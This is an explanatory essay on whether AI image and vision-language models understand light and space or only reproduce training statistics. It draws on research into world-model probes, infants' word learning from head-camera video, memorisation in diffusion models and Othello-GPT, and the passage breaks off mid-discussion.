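# Do AI Systems Understand Light and Space, or Only Reproduce Patterns in Their Training Data?

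## What does it mean to say that a model understands light or space?

Image generators are AI models that make or edit pictures from a text instruction. Vision-language models take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Both kinds now handle light and space well enough to seem right at a casual look. If asked for a lamp and a pencil pot on a desk, an image generator will usually put a bright patch under the lamp and a shadow behind the pot. A vision-language model given that picture can usually say which object is nearer. People disagree about whether this ability counts as understanding.

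A user of Blender Artists, a 3D graphics forum, asked in a thread titled *Do current A.I. image generators understand objects in 3D?* whether the generators work out the shapes of objects and light them accordingly or mimic the light and shadow of similar photos. One side argues that a generator has no notion of a scene's three dimensions because it was trained only on pixels and captions. They think it could learn at most a set of makeshift tricks from those, similar to making a collage from photographs. The other side argues that a generator must have learned something about depth, because researchers can turn one into a good depth estimator with little extra training. Some add that a model of limited size can handle more pictures by learning rules than by storing examples. On this view, a generator may assemble something like a scene internally and then draw it, though this is conjecture.

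Anand Bhattad, who works on computer vision, has found support for both sides. In slides from about 2024, he argued that several kinds of generators seem to "know" the depth of a scene and the directions its surfaces face. He also said that they get shadows and straight lines wrong.

Sceptics often compare models with small children. A toddler hears "cat" while a cat is in the room, sees it from several sides, touches it and chases it under the sofa. The child connects the word to something that exists whether or not anyone is talking about it, which philosophers call the word's referent. A model gets pictures with captions and can't interact with the animals they show. How much this difference matters depends partly on what the training consists of.

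### How the models learn

Training data are the pictures, videos, captions and text that a training program uses to adjust a model's internal settings. Most current image generators are diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture in steps. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete recipe for one. Its experiments combined 168 million images from twelve public collections, three of which contain images made by other AI models. A vision-language model wrote the caption for every image, so the word "cat" in a caption is a model's description of a picture of a cat.

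A single round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The program mixes a picture x with random noise e in a random proportion t, which gives t·x + (1 − t)·e. (In practice x is a compressed encoding of the picture.)
2. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the caption into lists of numbers.
3. The generator receives the mixture and the caption's numbers, and predicts the difference x − e, the direction that leads from the noise to the picture.
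4. The program compares the prediction with the true difference and shifts the generator's settings a little to shrink the error.

Researchers call this version flow matching. Zeng and colleagues trained the generator for 500,000 rounds with 512 images per round, so training used each image about one and a half times on average. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and changes it according to its own predictions, here in 250 small steps.

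The training procedure has no explicit terms for lamps, surfaces or distances. "Statistical association" here covers both which pictures tend to go with which words and which parts of a picture tend to go together. For example, if most photographs with a bright left cheek have a dark right one, a generator lowers its error by reproducing that pattern.

Vision-language models learn in a different direction, from pictures to words. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows the common design. A vision encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connector pools neighbouring patches and converts them into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model then produces text. Training begins with captions and with pointing at things in images, then moves on to questions and answers about images and video. People supplied some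 of the data directly by describing video clips aloud and, for another part of the data, by clicking on the exact spot where an object appeared.

The score depends on the text, however. In the training that *GroundAnything* (2026) describes for another model of this type, the error counts only the words of the answer and leaves out the visual input. An internal mistake about the layout of a room costs the model nothing unless it leads to a wrong word. The association runs from patterns of pixels to text, and where the training includes pointing, to positions in the picture. (Both of these works use "grounding" for that kind of pointing. In the wider debate, grounding is whatever connects a word or an internal state to the thing in the world that it is about, which is a good deal more than a position in a picture.)

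Text-only models have the simplest task, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from sources such as web pages and scientific papers. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that came next in the text. Later stages add worked examples and feedback on answers. These models learn associations only among words, such as "shadow" with "long" and "evening", so whatever they learn about light comes from what people have written.

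### One picture, many scenes

There is a reason to doubt that pictures could ever teach a model about scenes, and a short formula shows it. For a matte surface under one distant light,

brightness = albedo × light strength × max(0, n·l)

Albedo is the share of incoming light that the surface reflects, independent of the lighting. White paint has a high albedo and charcoal a low one. The surface normal n and the light direction l are arrows of length one; n points straight out of the surface, and l points towards the light. Their dot product n·l is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 where the surface faces the light squarely, 0.5 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90. Past 90 degrees, as on the dark side of a ball, the cosine is negative, but the formula uses zero because a surface cannot receive a negative amount of light. Shading is the variation in brightness that comes from this angle.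 The formula leaves out shiny highlights, light that bounces between walls, and shadows that one object casts on another.

A picture alone does not determine the scene it shows. Under a light of strength 1, a grey pixel with brightness 0.4 could show pale paint with albedo 0.8 at 60 degrees to the light, where the shading is 0.5, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. It could also show darker paint with albedo 0.5 at about 37 degrees, where the shading is 0.8. If the light could also be dimmer, still more combinations would give the same brightness.

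In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen image generators to paint grey matte balls into photographs of real rooms, then used the balls to estimate the lighting. A ball has a known shape, and its visible half has surface normals in every direction towards the camera. The brightness ratio between two lit points is (n₁·l)/(n₂·l), where n₁ and n₂ are the normals and l is the light's direction. Albedo and light strength cancel out, so the ball reveals the light's direction. The researchers did not measure the light's strength, because a pale ball in weak light matches a dark ball in strong light. The generators also had trouble with albedo, and specifying it in the instruction did not change the brightness of the painted balls much.

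Different combinations of paint and light can produce the same picture. To infer the scene, a person or a machine has to favour likely scenes over unlikely ones, for instance by assuming that paint tends to change abruptly and shading gradually. These preferences are themselves statistics about the world. If a surface with a reflectance of 0.8 under a light level of 0.5 gives a pixel value of 0.4, an image generator's training scores only the 0.4. A correct pixel therefore does not prove that the model represents paint and light separately.

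### Four things "understand" can mean

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both pioneers of neural networks, have reached opposite conclusions about much the same systems. Hinton holds that today's language models understand language and can have experiences as humans do. LeCun has said that current AI systems are less smart than a household cat and do not understand the world. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that such disputes are often less about the facts than about the criteria for understanding. Some people judge understanding by behaviour, others by the organisation of internal states, and others by the connection to perception and action. For light and space, it helps to distinguish four meanings of "understand".

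Someone may mean that the model holds an internal variable, such as depth or the direction of the light, and that this variable drives the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn this into a set of tests. By a world model they mean a representation, inside the network, of the state of the world that produced its input. Suppose the variable is light direction:

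- A simple function, often a linear probe, must be able to read the direction out of the network's internal activity. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train for this purpose.
- An equally simple function must fail on the raw input. Otherwise the information was lying there from the start and the network did not have to learn it.
- An equally simple function must also fail on the output. Otherwise the task itself forced the network to compute the variable, as it would in a network whose job is to report light direction.
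- Changing the internal activity on purpose must change the output to match. Researchers call this an intervention.

The last test matters because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. Li and colleagues describe a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, which contained a single neuron that tracked the reviewer's mood. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. The equivalent test for an image generator would be to shift its internal representation of the light's direction from left to right and check that the shadows change direction to match.

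"Understand" may also mean getting new cases right. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) distinguishes this competence, which is a matter of behaviour, from understanding, a property of the mind that people use as a proxy for competence because nobody can test every case. The evidence for competence comes from outputs, especially for scenes that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data in a way that matters to the task. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a lookup table, and it would be odd to say the table has a model of the game. Nobody could build such a table for all possible photographs, so success on truly new scenes counts for more than success at tic-tac-toe. But it is hard to know which scenes are new because, as Zeng and colleagues note, the makers of leading image generators often do not disclose their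 training data.

A model may also infer the state of a scene but draw it badly, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) observes, so a crooked shadow alone does not show that the model lacks an internal variable for that state.

Another demand is that the model's words refer to things in the world. The example of the toddler and the cat concerns this demand, as does the symbol grounding problem in philosophy, which asks how symbols can get their meaning from anything except more symbols. The relevant evidence is how the words became connected to things, and whether the system can check a word against the thing when the two disagree. A depth variable may track depth across millions of pictures without settling whether the model's word "far" is about rooms and streets or only about pictures of them. *Beyond World Models* (2025) raises a related doubt about whether representations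 that track objects and their states amount to human-like understanding.

Finally, some people use "understand" to mean that the system has experiences, so that being in bright light feels like something to it, as it does to a person who steps out of a cinema at noon. Probes, interventions and picture benchmarks do not test for this, because each could give the same result whether or not the model experiences anything.

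### Are statistics and understanding alternatives?

*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models*, a June 2026 World Labs essay by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, uses the ideas of statistics and understanding together, although much of the dispute assumes that a model has only one or the other. In the essay, "world model" means a whole AI system, not a representation inside one. Li writes that language models learn the statistics of text, while "world models learn the statistical structure of space and time", including how light falls on a surface. Li founded World Labs, a startup that builds AI models of three-dimensional environments. The company announced in September that it was joining the chip maker AMD, according to its *Research & Insights* page.

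The essay calls systems that only produce pictures "renderers" and says they have no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure. The buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above but become incoherent when one tries to drive between them. Yet the essay also describes rendering, simulating and planning as projections of one underlying understanding. A model that truly understood how a cup sits on a table should be able to draw the cup from any angle, predict what a push would do to it and plan a hand's grasp. The essay reports no measurements to support these claims, and it comes from a company that sells simulation products. LeCun, as quoted in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), is more specific and takes a world model to be whatever lets an AI agent predict the consequences of its own actions.

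Still, Li's phrasing seems right on one point, because the laws of light shape the statistics of photographs. In a million photographs of matte balls under a single lamp, brightness decreases as n·l decreases. A model that matched those statistics exactly would obey this rule on those photographs. That leaves open how the model does so, and whether it would still obey the rule if the lamp were in a position that appears in none of the photographs.

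Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, make the general version of this argument about language models. A doctor deciding whether to trust an AI model's diagnosis needs to know whether the model is following the causes of the disease or the wording of case reports. Calling its work "pattern-matching" does not help, because the term covers both. They argue that anyone who distinguishes between the two has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would rather avoid the word, because asking whether a network "understands" invites people to talk past each other. The two groups disagree less than it seems, because both would settle the matter by looking inside the network.

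A model may use more than one mechanism for the same task. Queloz and Beckmann describe how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, another determines that it ends in 5, and together they produce 95. An image generator could likewise combine a sound variable for depth with a crude rule about where shadows usually fall. Whether it depicted a given scene correctly would then depend on which of the two had more influence.

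## How does a toddler learn a label, and can a model learn from the same experience?

When a child hears "cat" as a cat crosses the kitchen, the word could refer to the animal, its tail, its colour or the act of walking past. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous with the invented word "gavagai", which someone says while pointing at a rabbit in a field. *Pragmatically Framed Cross-Situational Noun Learning Using Computational Reinforcement Models* explains that the word could refer to the rabbit, the field or the rabbit's colour. Everyday speech is even harder to interpret because children hear a continuous stream of words, many of which don't name objects, and the thing under discussion may be in another room.

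### How children narrow the choice

One shortcut, which psychologists call mutual exclusivity, is to assume that each thing has only one name, so a new word probably belongs to something the child can't name yet. *Combining Unsupervised and Supervised Learning for Sample Efficient Continuous Language Grounding* describes an experiment in which two-year-olds saw two familiar objects and one unfamiliar one. When the experimenter asked for the object with the unfamiliar name, the children picked the right one more than 70% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. This quick first match, called fast mapping, may not last. Children who received no feedback had worked out which object the experimenter meant without learning its name, and five minutes later they chose among the new objects at chance level.

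A child also has to extend a name to things nobody has labelled. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones taught two- and three-year-olds a made-up name for an object. The children tended to apply it to other objects of the same shape, even when the size or material differed. This shape bias helps only if a child can already recognise a shape from different sides and in different light, so the child needs some grasp of space before learning the word.

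Children can also combine evidence from several scenes. In *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, Smith and Yu (2008) showed 12- and 14-month-olds two objects at a time while a voice said two made-up words, with no hint about which word went with which object. For example, an infant might hear "bosa" and "manu" while seeing a star and a ring, and later hear "bosa" and "colat" while seeing the star and a cone. Only the star was there both times the infant heard "bosa". The infants later looked longer at the object that had always accompanied the word they heard. *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* concludes from such work that children don't face Quine's puzzle, which assumes they have only one scene to learn from.

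This kind of learning is statistical association, which sceptics say is all image models can do. Association therefore doesn't distinguish the toddler from the model, unless the toddler adds something to it.

One way toddlers may learn a label is by noticing what the speaker is attending to, though this ability seems to develop with age. *The Role of Saliency in Learning First Words* describes an experiment in which an adult looked at a dull object and named it while a more striking object was in view. Young infants attached the name to the striking one. The psychologist Dare Baldwin found that by 18 to 20 months, children need to see the speaker attending to an object before they connect a new word to it.

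### What is in place before words

Infants sort what they see long before they can name any of it. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of awake two-month-olds while they looked at pictures of three examples from each of twelve categories. After discarding scans with too much head movement, the researchers had data from 101 infants at two months and 44 at nine months.

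The researchers compared the pattern of brain activity for each picture with the pattern for every other picture. In the ventral visual cortex, which adults use to recognise objects, two pictures from one category tended to produce more similar patterns than pictures from different categories. This held even after they allowed for similarities in size, elongation, colour and compactness. The activity also separated animate from inanimate things. The correlation with an ideal split was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

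An artificial neural network grouped the pictures in a similar way. O'Doherty and colleagues infer that the features behind the infants' categories can be learned from the statistics of visual input. This result doesn't rule out an inborn contribution, and a brain scan can't show whether a two-month-old thinks of ducks as a kind of thing.

Infants also seem to expect hidden objects to stay where they are. In a 1985 experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, five-month-olds watched a screen swing backwards towards a box hidden behind it. They looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when it stopped at the box. Psychologists still argue about how much to infer from longer looking. But if the usual interpretation is right, children already have rough categories and some expectations about solid objects when they learn their first word.

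### Training a model on one child's recordings

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how many words a model could learn from a child's experience by association alone. Sam, an Australian boy, had worn a head camera for a few hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of this video, or about 1% of his waking hours. It gave them 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances that adults had said to him.

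Training went like this:

1. A vision encoder learned from the video frames alone, without any words. The researchers then froze nearly all its settings.
2. The program drew a batch of utterances and, for each one, a frame from about the same moment. The vision encoder turned each frame into a list of numbers, v.
3. A language encoder held a list of numbers for every word. It averaged the lists for the words in an utterance to get a single list, u.
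4. The program compared every frame with every utterance in the batch. It then adjusted the settings so that true pairs became more similar and all other pairs less similar.

The error for frame i is

−log [ exp(vᵢ·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ/τ) ]

where vᵢ·uᵢ is the similarity between the frame and its own utterance, and the sum covers all the utterances in the batch. The constant τ controls how heavily the program weighs small differences in similarity. Suppose the batch has only two utterances and τ is 0.07. If the frame has a similarity of 0.30 to its own utterance and 0.16 to the other, the fraction is 0.88 and the error is 0.13. If the two similarities were equal, the fraction would be 0.5 and the error 0.69. A matching formula scores each utterance against all the frames.

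The model links words to images as the infants linked "bosa" to the star, but on a larger scale. If many utterances containing "ball" come with frames that show something round, the numbers for "ball" move towards the numbers for those frames. The model has no built-in rule that words name whole objects or that two words have different meanings.

The test resembled one that psychologists use with infants. The model received a word and four pictures, and its answer was the picture whose numbers were most similar to the word's. For 22 common concepts, with pictures from Sam's own videos, it was right 61.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The researchers also tried 64 concepts with photographs of single objects on a white background, which look quite unlike a frame from a toddler's head camera. They ran both tests on several other models for comparison:

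| Model | Sam's videos (% correct) | Objects on white (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 25 |
| Trained on Sam's frames and utterances | 61.6 | 34.7 |
| Same, with utterances shuffled among frames | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| Same, with an untrained vision encoder | 38.0 | 23.4 |
| Linear probe trained on labelled frames | 81.6 | 90.7 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million web images with text | 66.7 | 99.4 |

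The shuffled version saw the same frames and words, so its failure shows that the model learned from their timing. The untrained vision encoder also did poorly, which suggests that having visual categories before learning words helps. The linear probe still scored 65.9% with only 1% of the labelled frames, and Vong and colleagues estimate that one labelled example is at least as useful as seven examples from ordinary speech.

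The model came close to CLIP on Sam's videos but fell far behind on objects shown against white backgrounds. There it scored above 50% on 16 of the 64 concepts and above chance on another 42. The drop isn't purely a failure to generalise, because the two tests also differ in vocabulary and some words were rare in training. "Ball" had 481 training examples, while "kayak" and "pizza" had three each. Still, much of what the model learned seems tied to how things looked in Sam's surroundings.

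Adults mostly said "hand" to Sam when he was playing with sand, so the model wrongly associated the word with sand. The adults had used the word correctly, and hands must have been visible in many other frames, but few of those frames came with the word. Nothing in the training method favored the body part over the sand as the word's meaning.

Evan Kidd, a psycholinguist not involved in the study, calls such results "existence proofs" in Science News' *How do babies learn words?*. They show that children could start learning words through association, but not that they do. Kidd wants to know whether the model makes the same mistakes as children, who may, for instance, call every man "Daddy". Verbs are likely to be harder for such a model, because when Sam ran, his camera recorded mostly shaking.

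### More children and harder tests

*On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2026) repeated the work with 500 hours of video from three children, including Sam. Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts. The 2024 study had taken its training and test frames from the same set of videos, so the model might have done well only because it was familiar with those occasions. A new model trained only on other videos of Sam scored 57.1% on the original test, which largely rules out that explanation.

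They also trained a separate model for each child and tested it on 41 concepts in frames from that child's videos. The best scores were 51% for Sam, 49% for a boy called Y and 43% for a girl called A, compared with 25% for guessing. Sam's score may be slightly inflated, because some of his test frames came from videos used in training. In A's recordings, the parents often talked to each other about things that were out of view. The models also did better than chance on the other children's videos, though worse than on their own child's. On images with white backgrounds, they scored about 36% for Sam, 30% for A and 28% for Y. Each child's main caregiver was a psychologist, so the speech in these homes may not be typical.

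Other researchers have changed the method. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a model that first picks out candidate objects and tracks them briefly around each utterance. This raised the 2024 model's accuracy on a 15-concept test by 2.6 percentage points. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) addresses Bowers's 2025 objection that such models train too differently from children to tell us anything about them. Sam's first model went through its recordings many times in shuffled order, whereas a child lives through each day once. The newer model saw the recordings once, in order, and still learned to connect words with their referents.

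A broader test gave a much less encouraging result. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained models on 863 hours of head-camera video from 31 children. Their test covers adjectives and grammar as well as nouns, and includes words that were rare in the training data. Guessing would score 50%. A model of the same general type as Sam's scored 53.6%, and one that learned by writing captions scored 50.5%. When the researchers trained the same two designs on a similar amount of captioned photographs, the scores rose to 66.5% and 61.9%.

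Lin and colleagues blame the loose connection between what children see and what they hear. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) had measured this connection in recordings from 19 children, using CLIP to score how well each utterance matched the child's view. Only about 13% of adult utterances matched closely. The rest included remarks like "Let's go to the park" and conversations between adults. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the measure missed objects that came into view just before or after someone named them.

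To test their explanation, Lin and colleagues assigned varying shares of the photograph captions to the wrong pictures. The first design's score fell steadily as that share rose, and reached chance when all the captions were wrong. But with 75% wrong it was still 61.2%, well above the score from the children's videos. So mismatched words probably aren't the whole problem. The utterances in the children's videos were also half as long as the captions, and the pictures from a toddler's camera are worse than a photographer's.

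The 2024 finding has therefore held up for common nouns in familiar homes. It gets weaker as the pictures become less like the child's surroundings, and nearly disappears on a wider range of words. Toddlers succeed with much the same input, so either they learn more from it or the recordings leave out something important.

### What the child does that the camera can't

Children do a lot to produce their own training data. Yu and Smith (2012), in *Embodied attention and word learning by toddlers*, put head cameras on six toddlers, about 18 months old, and on their parents while each pair played with unfamiliar toys. The parents had made-up names for the toys but did not know that a test would follow. Afterwards an experimenter put three toys in front of the child and asked for one by name. The children had learned the names their parents said while a single toy dominated the child's view,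 but not those said when the view was more cluttered.

These moments come about partly because toddlers have short arms and hold things close to their faces. Smith, Yu and Pereira found in *Not your mother's view* that one large object often blocks a toddler's view of the others, while the parent across the table sees all the toys at a similar size. Quine's problem mostly goes away when one toy fills the child's view, because there are few other things to attach the word to. The sample was small, with six parent-child pairs, although each child contributed thousands of frames.

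What children see also changes as their bodies do. Crawling infants mostly see the floor, while walking infants get a steadier view of people and things, according to research that Smith et al. review. AIhub's *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024) summarises a talk in which Linda Smith described a sort of natural curriculum. In the first months, babies favour simple, high-contrast patterns such as windows and ceiling fans. Young infants spend about 15 minutes of each waking hour looking at faces, and by 12 months children spend a third of their time looking at hands, especially hands that are doing something. The order may matter for models too. Smith cited research in which models learned later tasks faster if they had started with simple, baby-like images.

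Words for food and tableware are among the first that children learn. Clerkin, Hart and colleagues (2016), in *Real-world visual statistics and infants’ first-learned object names*, studied head-camera pictures from 147 family meals and found that a small set of objects was in view nearly all the time. In her talk, Smith said that people rarely spoke the names of common mealtime objects, but sometimes repeated a name several times within one meal. She thinks one such episode may be enough for a child to learn the word. The recordings can't confirm this because they show when a child heard a word, not when the child learned it.

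Toddlers also direct other people's attention. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes a recent study by Chen Yu's group in which parents read a picture book to their children while eye trackers recorded where both were looking. The children learned words more efficiently when they did the pointing themselves than when they followed their parents' lead. A child who points at a picture is in effect asking for its label, and hears it while looking at the picture.

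### Is the difference one of kind or of quantity?

Some of the child's advantage was already in the recordings. The camera was on Sam's head, so a ball he picked up filled the frame, and the adults around him talked about what he was doing. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that their model benefited from his actions and attention. Yu's group trained some object-recognition models on video from toddlers' head cameras and others on video from their parents' cameras during the same play. The models trained on the toddlers' video were better. To that extent, the child's activity produces better data, which a passive model can use.

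But a recording doesn't change in response to what the model has failed to learn. Sam picked up whatever looked interesting. Unlike a child, a model that has confused "hand" with sand can't hold up a hand and wait for someone to name it, or ask for one and see what it gets. This is a difference of kind between a child and a model that learns from recordings, but not necessarily between people and machines, since a robot could choose what to look at and ask about. Yu is helping to lead a new research centre on robots in homes and other everyday places, and one of its aims is to find out whether robots can learn from their surroundings as children do.

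How much touch matters is less clear. A child who turns a cup over in her hands learns about its far side and its weight, which the video doesn't capture. This plausibly makes the word "cup" mean more to her. But *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on language and the body, notes that the effects linking word meanings to bodily experience have not been found, or not been studied, in younger children.

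CLIP scored 99.4% on the white backgrounds after training on 400 million captioned images, so with enough captioned pictures, a model that has never held a cup can still match names to photographs. More head-camera video has helped less. When Vong and Lake used about three and a half times as much of Sam's speech and video as the 2024 study had, accuracy on the original test rose from 61.6% to 63.2%. Brenden Lake told Scientific American that current models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise in meaningful ways. The weak results on unfamiliar pictures suggest that this depends heavily on what counts as meaningful.

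Still, no model in these studies was trained on anything like a child's full experience. Sam was awake for nearly 7,000 hours over the period of his recordings. Lin and colleagues used 863 hours from 31 children, or about 28 hours each, which covers very little of any one child's life. A model trained on most of one child's waking hours might do a good deal better, even if it couldn't handle objects.

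## Do image models copy their training pictures or learn rules that extend to new ones?

The model trained on Sam's recordings did well on frames from his own home and much worse on objects against a white background. A model can succeed on familiar pictures in several ways, which give different results when the picture is new. For example, someone might ask an image generator for a teapot on a tiled floor with a lamp behind it when no training picture shows anything like this.

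A generator that stores its training pictures should produce a near-copy of the closest one, perhaps a teapot with the lamp in front. A generator that stitches together fragments of many pictures should get each small area right, but areas far apart may not fit together. For example, the highlight on the teapot might imply one lamp position and the shadow another. A generator that infers the scene would work out something like the positions of the lamp and the teapot and derive the picture from them. The highlight and shadow should then agree, even for lamp positions missing from the training pictures.

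### Storing pictures

Oddly, a diffusion model that minimised its training error perfectly could only copy. Kamb and Ganguli explain why in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024). Many training pictures could have produced the same noisy mixture z = t·x + (1 − t)·e, so the guess with the lowest average error is a weighted average of all of them. Adapted to the flow-matching training described earlier, the weight of training picture xᵢ is

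wᵢ = exp(−‖z − t·xᵢ‖² / 2(1 − t)²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − t·xⱼ‖² / 2(1 − t)²)

where ‖z − t·xᵢ‖² is the squared distance between the mixture and a faded version of that picture. Suppose there are two training pictures, at squared distances of 1.0 and 1.5. When the share of noise, 1 − t, is 0.5, the closer picture gets 73% of the weight. When the noise has fallen to 0.2, the same distances give it 99.8%. Each step also moves the result towards the picture with the most weight, which increases that weight further, so the process ends at one of the training pictures. Anything new that a generator makes therefore comes from falling short of its training goal.

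Image generators sometimes copy their training pictures. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, a generator with 890 million adjustable settings that had learned from 160 million images. They chose the 350,000 training images with the most duplicates, because these were the most likely to be copied. They then generated 500 pictures from each image's caption and looked for captions that repeatedly produced nearly the same picture. They recovered 94 training images almost exactly, or about one in 3,700 of those they tried.

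Google's Imagen copied more. The same method recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images in its training data and 3 of the 500 most unusual ones, which appeared only once. The researchers also tested 10,000 unusual images on Stable Diffusion and found no copies. They then trained sixteen small generators on halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. About a million pictures from these models included copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the set. All these figures count only near-exact copies, so they exclude a generated portrait that is recognisably Barack Obama but matches no particular photograph.

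How much a model copies depends on the number of training pictures and the length of training. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained small diffusion models on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale photographs of faces, each 32 pixels wide. A model with 4 million parameters made good faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs it had. Copies appeared later, after roughly 300 steps per photograph, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and nearly 10 million for the largest set. If training stops between these two points, the model makes good faces that aren't copies.

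Memorisation seems to be delayed because neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and memorising requires a function that changes sharply. When little noise is left, a slight change in the mixture of picture and noise makes the perfect guess jump from one training picture to another. The smooth version is much the same whichever photographs are in the training set. The delay persisted when every training step used all the photographs, so it isn't simply due to each one coming up less often. Above a certain number of photographs, which depends on the model's size, the model can't memorise them however long it trains.

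These models were small and their pictures tiny, but they began copying after training had used each photograph about 150,000 times. The recipe by Zeng and colleagues used each image about one and a half times. The comparison is loose because larger models memorise sooner and a picture with hundreds of duplicates is used far more often than the average. Even so, wholesale copying looks unlikely in large generators.

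*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) recounts that two diffusion models that start from the same noise often make nearly identical pictures, even when they were trained on separate parts of a dataset. This is even harder to explain by storage, because two models with no stored pictures in common should retrieve different ones.

### Stitching patches together

Kamb and Ganguli's theory explains why simple diffusion models don't copy their training pictures perfectly. These models use convolutional networks, which change each pixel based on a limited window around it and apply the same calculation everywhere. Kamb and Ganguli derive the best guess possible under those two restrictions. The formula stays almost the same, but it compares small patches instead of whole pictures. Each pixel moves towards the central pixels of the training patches that most resemble its surroundings, whichever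 picture or position those patches come from. Distant parts of the result can therefore match patches from different training pictures.

In the simplest example, the training set has one all-black picture and one all-white picture. Perfect copying can only return one of these. With windows of 3 × 3 pixels, the local version can return any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour in its window. For instance, it can return stripes two pixels wide, although neither training picture has stripes. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

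The theory can use the training set and the starting noise to predict the particular picture a network will produce. It requires no training itself and takes only the size of the window at each stage from the trained network. Kamb and Ganguli compared its predictions with the outputs of trained convolutional networks on four sets of small images, including handwritten digits, clothes and faces. The median r², the share of variation in pixel values that the prediction accounts for, was between 0.89 and 0.96. For one network trained on faces, the predictions were better when patches had to come from the same position in the training pictures. That makes sense if eyes and mouths are always in roughly the same place.

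The theory even reproduces a well-known type of mistake, as both it and the trained networks produced trousers with three legs. The window is large early on, when the broad layout forms, but shrinks to less than about five pixels near the end. At that stage, one part of a picture can turn into a trouser leg without any information about how many legs there are already. This mechanism would work well for shading on a small curved surface, which depends mostly on what is nearby, but matching a shadow to a lamp across the room would be much harder.

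The fit is worse for networks with attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence one another and which many current generators use. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, the stitching theory's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory of pure copying. In the most common case, the network seemed to form a coherent object from the predicted mosaic, which the theory doesn't explain. Locality doesn't fully explain simpler networks either. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) describes local convolutional models that made copies or heavily blurred images, and argues that details of the network's design matter as well as window size. Stitching is therefore a good theory of small convolutional generators, but it doesn't fully explain the systems people mostly argue about.

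### Would a small model do better to learn rules?

Stable Diffusion has between five and six parameters for each training image, and each full-size image consists of 786,432 numbers, so the model can't have stored most of the images in any detail. People who think that generators infer scenes often argue from this kind of limit. For example, a complete set of photographs of a ball under a lamp, with 100 lamp positions, 100 ball positions, 20 shades of paint and 50 sizes, would contain 10 million pictures. The shading formula covers all of them with a few numbers for each picture, so a model with limited room should do better by learning the formula.

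Bonnaire and colleagues' results support the first half of this argument, since a model cannot memorise its training pictures when there are too many for its size. They describe what it learns instead as a smooth interpolation between examples, which need not be a law of optics. Storing reusable patches would also save space. Training favours any regularity that reduces the error, even if it isn't the one that produced the pictures.

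Shortcut learning is researchers' term for a model relying on a simple cue that works as well as the real rule on the training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, produced a clear case with simulated videos of moving shapes. In training, every ball was red and every square was blue. When they gave the model the opening frames of a video with a blue ball, it turned the ball into a square as it continued the video. Red squares likewise turned into balls, with no exceptions in 1,400 tests.

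In the training videos, "blue things are squares" worked just as well as "things keep their shape", so training didn't favour the second rule, which is the one a person would expect to hold. When the researchers tested other pairs of features in the same way, the model put colour ahead of size, size ahead of speed and speed ahead of shape. Limited capacity doesn't favour the rule either, because the shortcut is just as compact.

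### A board game and a solar system

The clearest evidence that a model can infer a hidden state comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a language model that learned to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves. The lists contained only the names of squares and did not show the board or state the rules. In one version, the games consisted of random legal moves, so the model could not use players' habits to predict the next move.

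Othello-GPT's moves were nearly always legal, and its internal activity contained the state of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to a listener who hears the moves of a game and starts calling out legal ones. If you then found two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid matching your board, you would conclude that the listener was keeping track of the game.

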